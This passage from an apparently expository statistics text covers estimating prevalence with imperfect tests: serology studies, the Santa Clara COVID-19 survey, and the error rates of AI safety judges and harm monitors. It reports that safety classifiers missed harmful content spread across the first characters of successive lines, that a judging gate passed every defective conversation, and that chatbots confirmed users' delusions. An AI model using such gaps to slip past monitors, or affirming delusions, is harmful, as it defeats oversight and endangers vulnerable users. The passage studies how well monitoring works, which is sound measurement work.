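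Joseph and colleagues also show that if an analyst treats the error rates as known, fixing serology's sensitivity at 0.80 and its specificity at 0.70, the 95% interval for prevalence runs from 78% to 99%. This interval is about a quarter as wide as the one in the table, although both come from the same 125 positive results.

Using both tests together gave a median of 0.76 and the interval from 0.52 to 0.91 that Dendukuri and colleagues later hoped to narrow. Two tests on one population do not identify prevalence even if their errors are independent, as this analysis assumes, so the estimate still depends on the prior. Widening every prior range for the tests by 0.10 lowered the bottom of the interval from 0.52 to 0.41, and narrowing the ranges by the same amount raised it to 0.58. A reader who accepts the experts' ranges can conclude that infection was common, probably affecting at least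 two in five of the refugees, but the counts do not support a much more precise statement.

### Fifty positive tests in Santa Clara County

In early April 2020, Bendavid and colleagues tested 3,330 residents of Santa Clara County, California, for antibodies to the virus that causes COVID-19. Fifty tests (1.5%) were positive. After adjusting for differences in sex, ethnicity and zip code between the sample and the county, they estimated that 2.5% to 4.2% of residents had antibodies. That range would mean 50 to 85 times as many infections as reported cases. It also implied that the virus killed 0.12% to 0.2% of the people it infected, compared with estimates of 0.5% to 1% from other areas.

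The team knew more about its test than the Montreal researchers knew about theirs. The test was negative for 399 of 401 samples known to lack antibodies, which suggests a specificity of 99.5%, and positive for 103 of 122 samples known to have them, which suggests a sensitivity of 84%. But when only 1.5% of tests are positive, an error of half a percentage point in specificity greatly changes the estimate of how many people have antibodies.

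The following table shows how the prevalence among the people tested depends on the test's specificity when the sensitivity is held at 103/122. The last column gives the probability that a test with the specificity in that row would make no more than two mistakes on 401 negative samples, as this one did.

| Specificity | Expected false positives among 3,330 people | Implied prevalence | Probability of two or fewer mistakes in 401 |
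|---|---|---|---|
| 0.998 | 7 | 1.5% | 95% |
| 0.995 | 16 | 1.2% | 68% |
| 0.990 | 33 | 0.6% | 24% |
| 0.985 | 50 | 0.0% | 6% |

If the specificity were 0.985, false positives would account for all 50 positive results. The validation data make this specificity unlikely but do not rule it out, so the lower end of a 95% interval for prevalence reaches zero. Gelman and Carpenter fitted a model with flat priors on prevalence, sensitivity and specificity, and obtained an interval from 0 to 1.8%.

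Testing more residents would have removed at most about a quarter of the estimate's variance. In the Rogan–Gladen variance formula, uncertainty about specificity contributes nearly three times as much as sampling error in the 1.5% positive rate.

Bendavid and colleagues later revised their report to include 13 studies of the test's specificity and three of its sensitivity. They pooled the results, which assumes the error rates were the same in every study. Gelman and Carpenter cite an analysis by Will Fithian that found the specificity data incompatible with this assumption, so they used a hierarchical model, in which each study has its own error rates drawn from a common distribution. The analyst must choose a prior for how much the rates vary between studies.

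With a weak prior, the interval for prevalence ran from 0 to 16%. A prevalence of 16% is compatible with 1.5% positive tests only if the test detects fewer than one infection in ten. Three sensitivity studies were too few to exclude a test that poor, though nobody thought it was. With a stronger prior, which expects sensitivities in different studies to be fairly similar, the same data gave an interval from 0.1% to 2.1%.

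These intervals describe the people tested, before any adjustment to match the county, so we cannot compare their upper ends directly with the original 4.2%. The lower ends are a more serious problem for the original claim, because if the sample might have contained almost no past infections, reweighting it cannot establish that at least 2.5% of the county had been infected. Gelman and Carpenter say that the data are consistent with the claim and also with an infection rate near zero, and that nobody believes the true rate was zero.

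### A judge that reported no failures

Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an AI agent that takes food and drink orders for a Singapore coffee brand. They looked for service defects, such as adding items the customer had not ordered or mishandling the final confirmation. An AI judge scored each test conversation, and an automatic check, which they call the operational gate, then passed or failed it. Human reviewers read the full transcripts to find what the gate had missed.

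In one batch, the reviewers identified nine recurring problems, of which the automated system had caught two, a recall of 22% (95% confidence interval 6% to 55%). In a batch of 100 conversations, the gate reported no failures, but the reviewers confirmed 23 defects. The gate's recall was 0 out of 23, with an upper confidence limit of 14%, and nobody measured its specificity.

The 22% may not describe the gate. The numbering of the conversations suggests that the first batch is part of the second, in which the gate failed nothing. The two catches probably came from a separate log of the judge's quality scores.

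#### Why no correction was possible

When the flag rate is zero, the Rogan–Gladen formula becomes (Sp − 1)/(Se + Sp − 1). For a better-than-chance judge, this is zero if the specificity is perfect and negative otherwise, so the formula cannot recover the 23 defects whatever the judge's error rates are.

The gate flagged none of the 100 conversations, so the upper confidence limit for its flag rate is 3.7%. If the gate were known to catch at least 22% of defective conversations, the upper limit for the defect rate would be about 17%. But its measured recall in this batch was zero, so there was no basis for any such limit.

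A design fault caused the zero. The gate fails a conversation only if the agent crashes, returns nothing or breaks a fixed rule, and it never uses the judge's quality scores. It passed all 220 conversations in the current set, although the judge noted a suspected bug in 125 of them. Of these notes, 114 described problems with the order confirmation or the shopping cart. The judge's scoring form had no category for such problems, so 113 of the 114 ended up under "brand voice".

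An accuracy figure for the model inside a judge can be misleading. The flag-rate equation uses the error rates of the whole system that produces the published number, including its scoring form and its rule for turning scores into flags.

A flag rate above zero would not have solved the problem either. In an earlier set of 381 conversations, the gate reported 121 failures (32%), all in conversations where the agent had not responded. It passed all 144 conversations in which the agent had responded and the judge had noted a quality problem, so its flags carried no information about the quality of the agent's responses.

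Zhang and colleagues nevertheless calculate that a gate with a 10% flag rate and a recall of about 0.2 implies a true defect rate between 29% and 56%. They call the estimate illustrative because it assumes a specificity of at least 0.95 and uses a recall that counts recurring problems instead of individual conversations. With a specificity of 0.90, the same flag rate would be consistent with no defects. Applying their assumptions to the earlier flag rate of 32% gives a corrected defect rate above 100%, so the gate cannot have those error rates.

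The human reviews are better evidence of how common defects are, but they are inexact. Two people independently labelled 80 conversations without seeing the judge's scores, and one found defects in 15 while the other found them in 9. The test conversations also contained an unusually large share of difficult orders, so neither figure estimates the defect rate for ordinary customers.

### Measured error rates of AI harm judges

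It is hard for a developer that hasn't tested its own judge to justify using limits on sensitivity and specificity from published tests of other judges, because recent results vary so much.

In *Who Judges the Judges?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested seven safety classifiers on chatbot responses to Chinese prompts. The main results cover 35,508 responses to prompts the team had altered to disguise harmful requests. Excluding a few disputed cases, 20.1% of the responses had a reference label of "unsafe". The table gives each classifier's reported error rates and the Youden index and flag rate they imply.

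| Judge | Sensitivity | Specificity | Youden index | Flag rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YuFeng-XGuard | 0.64 | 0.88 | 0.51 | 23% |
| Qwen3Guard, counting "disputed" as unsafe | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.45 | 24% |
| MD-Judge | 0.47 | 0.92 | 0.39 | 16% |
| Qwen3Guard, counting "disputed" as safe | 0.45 | 0.93 | 0.39 | 15% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.43 | 0.92 | 0.35 | 15% |
| NeMo Guard | 0.26 | 0.94 | 0.20 | 10% |
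| WildGuard | 0.23 | 0.97 | 0.20 | 7% |
| PolyGuard | 0.43 | 0.31 | −0.25 | 64% |

The classifiers would give harm rates from 7% to 64% on essentially the same responses. YuFeng-XGuard's flag rate is close to the true rate, but only because the 44% of its flags that are false happen to be about as numerous as the unsafe responses it misses. PolyGuard flags a larger share of safe responses than of unsafe ones, so even the mild assumption that a judge is better than chance can fail on unusual data.

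These error rates probably do not apply to ordinary traffic, because the prompts were designed to mislead and all the safe responses were answers to risky requests. On the unaltered prompts, most classifiers disagreed with the reference labels much less often. Error rates also varied with the kind of disguise. When the harmful content was spread across the first characters of successive lines, none of the seven classifiers caught more than 26% of the unsafe responses.

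Three AI models produced the initial reference labels, a fourth reviewed disagreements, and human experts checked only a sample, so mistakes that the models share may remain. The labels also depend on the company's safety policy. For example, one response counted as unsafe because it accurately translated a French sentence that called smoking one of life's pleasures. YuFeng-XGuard labelled it safe, which would be correct under a policy that permits such translations.

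General-purpose language models vary just as much. *AICompanionBench* (2026) measured false positive rates for 20 model configurations on harmless conversations with AI companions. The rates ranged from 0.03 for a small Qwen model to 0.90 for Mistral Medium 3, with a median of 0.26. GPT-5.4's rate was 0.26, Claude Opus 4.6's was 0.23 and Claude Sonnet 4.6's was 0.09. Therefore, neither a model's size nor its maker reliably predicts its specificity.

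Some judges do much better at finding harm. *SARSteer* (2025), which proposes a way to make audio-language models refuse harmful requests, compared its judge with human labels on 500 responses. The judge flagged 183 of the 186 responses that people considered unsafe and 43 of the 314 that they considered safe, so its sensitivity was 98.4% and its specificity 86.3%. The paper gives the false negative rate as 3/500, which divides the missed cases by all responses. The correct denominator is the number of unsafe responses, which gives 3/186, or 1.6%.

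From these results, the paper concludes that the judge's reported rates are upper bounds on the true rate of successful attacks. With these error rates, that is true only when fewer than about 89% of responses are unsafe, because above that level missed cases outnumber false flags.

A judge's error rates can also change with the wording or language of a response. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* reports that language models often give different verdicts on translations and paraphrases of the same response.

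Across these tests, sensitivity ranges from 0.23 to 0.98 and specificity from 0.10 to 0.97. If the developer in the running example lowered its assumed minimum sensitivity from 0.70 to 0.23, the upper end of its identification region would rise from 14.3% to about 43%. The developer would need evidence about its own judge, on its own traffic, to justify the 0.70 minimum.

### Rates that AI developers have published

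AI developers have published estimates of how often rare, serious problems appear in their traffic. These rates are far lower than those in the earlier examples, so false flags matter even more.

#### OpenAI's mental-health estimates

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal ideation or intent. For possible signs of psychosis or mania, the figures are 0.07% of users and 0.01% of messages. These rates describe what users write, not harmful replies from ChatGPT, but the same equation applies.

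OpenAI does not report the sensitivity or specificity of its detection system, how many users and messages it examined, or whether it corrected the rates for detection errors. These omissions don't show that the figures are wrong. The company calls them initial estimates that may change materially, and it warns that small differences in measurement can significantly change such low rates. It explains in a footnote that detecting a useful share of unsafe conversations means tolerating some false positives. It compares the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

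If the published percentages are uncorrected flag rates, we can calculate what they imply about the true harm rate under stated limits on the judge's error rates. The table assumes a sensitivity of at least 0.70 and shows how the lower end of the identification region depends on the minimum specificity. It also includes a rate from Anthropic's Claude, discussed below.

| Published rate | Lower end if Sp ≥ 0.85 | Lower end if Sp ≥ 0.9995 | Lower end if Sp ≥ 0.9999 | Upper end |
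|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT users, suicidal planning or intent: 0.15% | 0 | 0.100% | 0.140% | 0.214% |
| ChatGPT messages, suicidal ideation or intent: 0.05% | 0 | 0 | 0.040% | 0.071% |
| ChatGPT users, psychosis or mania: 0.07% | 0 | 0.020% | 0.060% | 0.100% |
| Claude conversations, severe reality distortion potential: 0.076% | 0 | 0.026% | 0.066% | 0.109% |

A better-than-chance detector that flags 0.15% of users must have a specificity of at least 99.85% across all the users it screens. This is much higher than any specificity in the benchmark tests above, but every flag could still be false. To show that at least 0.10% of users are true cases, OpenAI would need to know that the specificity is at least 99.95%.

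Error rates for users can also differ greatly from error rates for messages. Suppose a detector wrongly flags one in 100,000 harmless messages, its mistakes are independent, and one flagged message is enough to count a user. Each week, it would wrongly count about 0.1% of people who send 100 harmless messages, which is two-thirds of the published 0.15%. OpenAI does not explain how it combines messages into a rate for users, so we cannot tell whether this applies to its figure.

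OpenAI also estimates that an update to GPT-5 reduced responses that fell short of its desired behaviour by 65% to 80% in production traffic, depending on the topic. If these percentages come from flag rates and the grader's error rates were the same before and after the update, the true relative reduction was at least as large. OpenAI does not report whether the error rates were the same. Clinicians who compared the updated model with the older GPT-4o on difficult conversations found 39% to 52% fewer undesired responses. This is evidence of improvement that does not depend on an automated grader, but the baseline model and the conversations were different.

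OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* explains that error rates on the company's new mental-health evaluations do not represent average production traffic, because OpenAI built the evaluations around cases that its models were not yet handling well.

#### Anthropic's study of 1.5 million conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) gives more information about accuracy. The study, led by Anthropic researchers, examined 1,499,397 randomly chosen Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. The researchers looked for several problems, including "reality distortion potential", which they rate as severe when, for example, the AI confirms a user's delusional beliefs. Claude Haiku 4.5 screened the conversations and passed 110,233 of them to Claude Opus 4.5, which rated each problem as none, mild, moderate or severe.

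The system rated reality distortion potential as severe in about 1,140 conversations, or 0.076% of them. Sampling error is small, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.072% to 0.080%. From this rate and those for similar problems, the paper concludes that severe cases occur in fewer than one in a thousand conversations.

To check the ratings, a person labelled 50 conversations on seven scales, giving 350 comparisons. Claude Opus 4.5 matched the person's level in 74% of them and was within one level in 96%. Neither figure gives the sensitivity or specificity for severe cases. If the person chose "moderate" and the model chose "severe", the rating counts as within one level, but it is a false flag in the published rate. The sample also contained only English conversations on which users had given feedback, and deliberately included extra cases that an earlier classifier had called severe.

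In a separate test, the screening step discarded 11.7% of the conversations that the full classifier rated moderate or severe on at least one of three main measures. The test compared two models, so it doesn't show how many cases both would miss.

The claim that the true rate is below one in a thousand requires only an assumption about sensitivity. If the whole system catches at least 76% of severe cases, the true rate is at most 0.076%/0.76, or 0.1%. If the screening step keeps 88% of severe cases, the second model must recognize at least 86% of those it receives for the system to reach 76%. That is plausible, but the published accuracy figures do not establish it. With the table's minimum sensitivity of 0.70, the upper end of the range for the true rate is 0.109%, slightly above one in a thousand.

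The lower end depends on the false positive rate, which the validation sample was far too small to measure at this level. Even if all 50 conversations had been free of severe distortion and the model had rated every one correctly, the upper confidence limit for its false positive rate would be about 6%, nearly 80 times the published rate of 0.076%. Showing that the false positive rate is below 0.076% would take roughly 3,900 harmless conversations with no false "severe" ratings.

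Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that their classifiers sometimes make mistakes and warn against treating the results as precise estimates. To illustrate the scale of the problem, they apply the 0.076% to a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, which gives about 76,000 severe cases a day. If sensitivity is at least 0.70 and there is no better information about specificity, the true number could be anywhere from 0 to 109,000.

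The study reports a rate of 0.048% for a rarer outcome, signs that a user had actually adopted a distorted belief. The team adjusted the classifier for this outcome until it agreed with their judgement on a handful of examples. They argue that a classifier prone to false positives would have produced many false flags in the larger dataset the examples came from. A low flag rate shows that the false positive rate is low, but a false positive rate of 0.048% would be enough to produce every flag. They also suggest that 0.048% is probably an underestimate, because users may never return to describe the consequences. This is a good reason to expect missed cases, but the rate is an underestimate only if missed cases outnumber false flags.

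Reviewing flagged conversations could raise the lower end with little work. If reviewers examined a random 100 of the 1,140 conversations rated severe and confirmed 60, at least about 0.046% of all conversations would be severe, or 0.038% after allowing for sampling error, however many severe cases the system had missed. Lowering the upper end would require evidence about the nearly 1.5 million conversations that the system did not rate as severe, where true cases may be too rare to find in a random sample of a few hundred.
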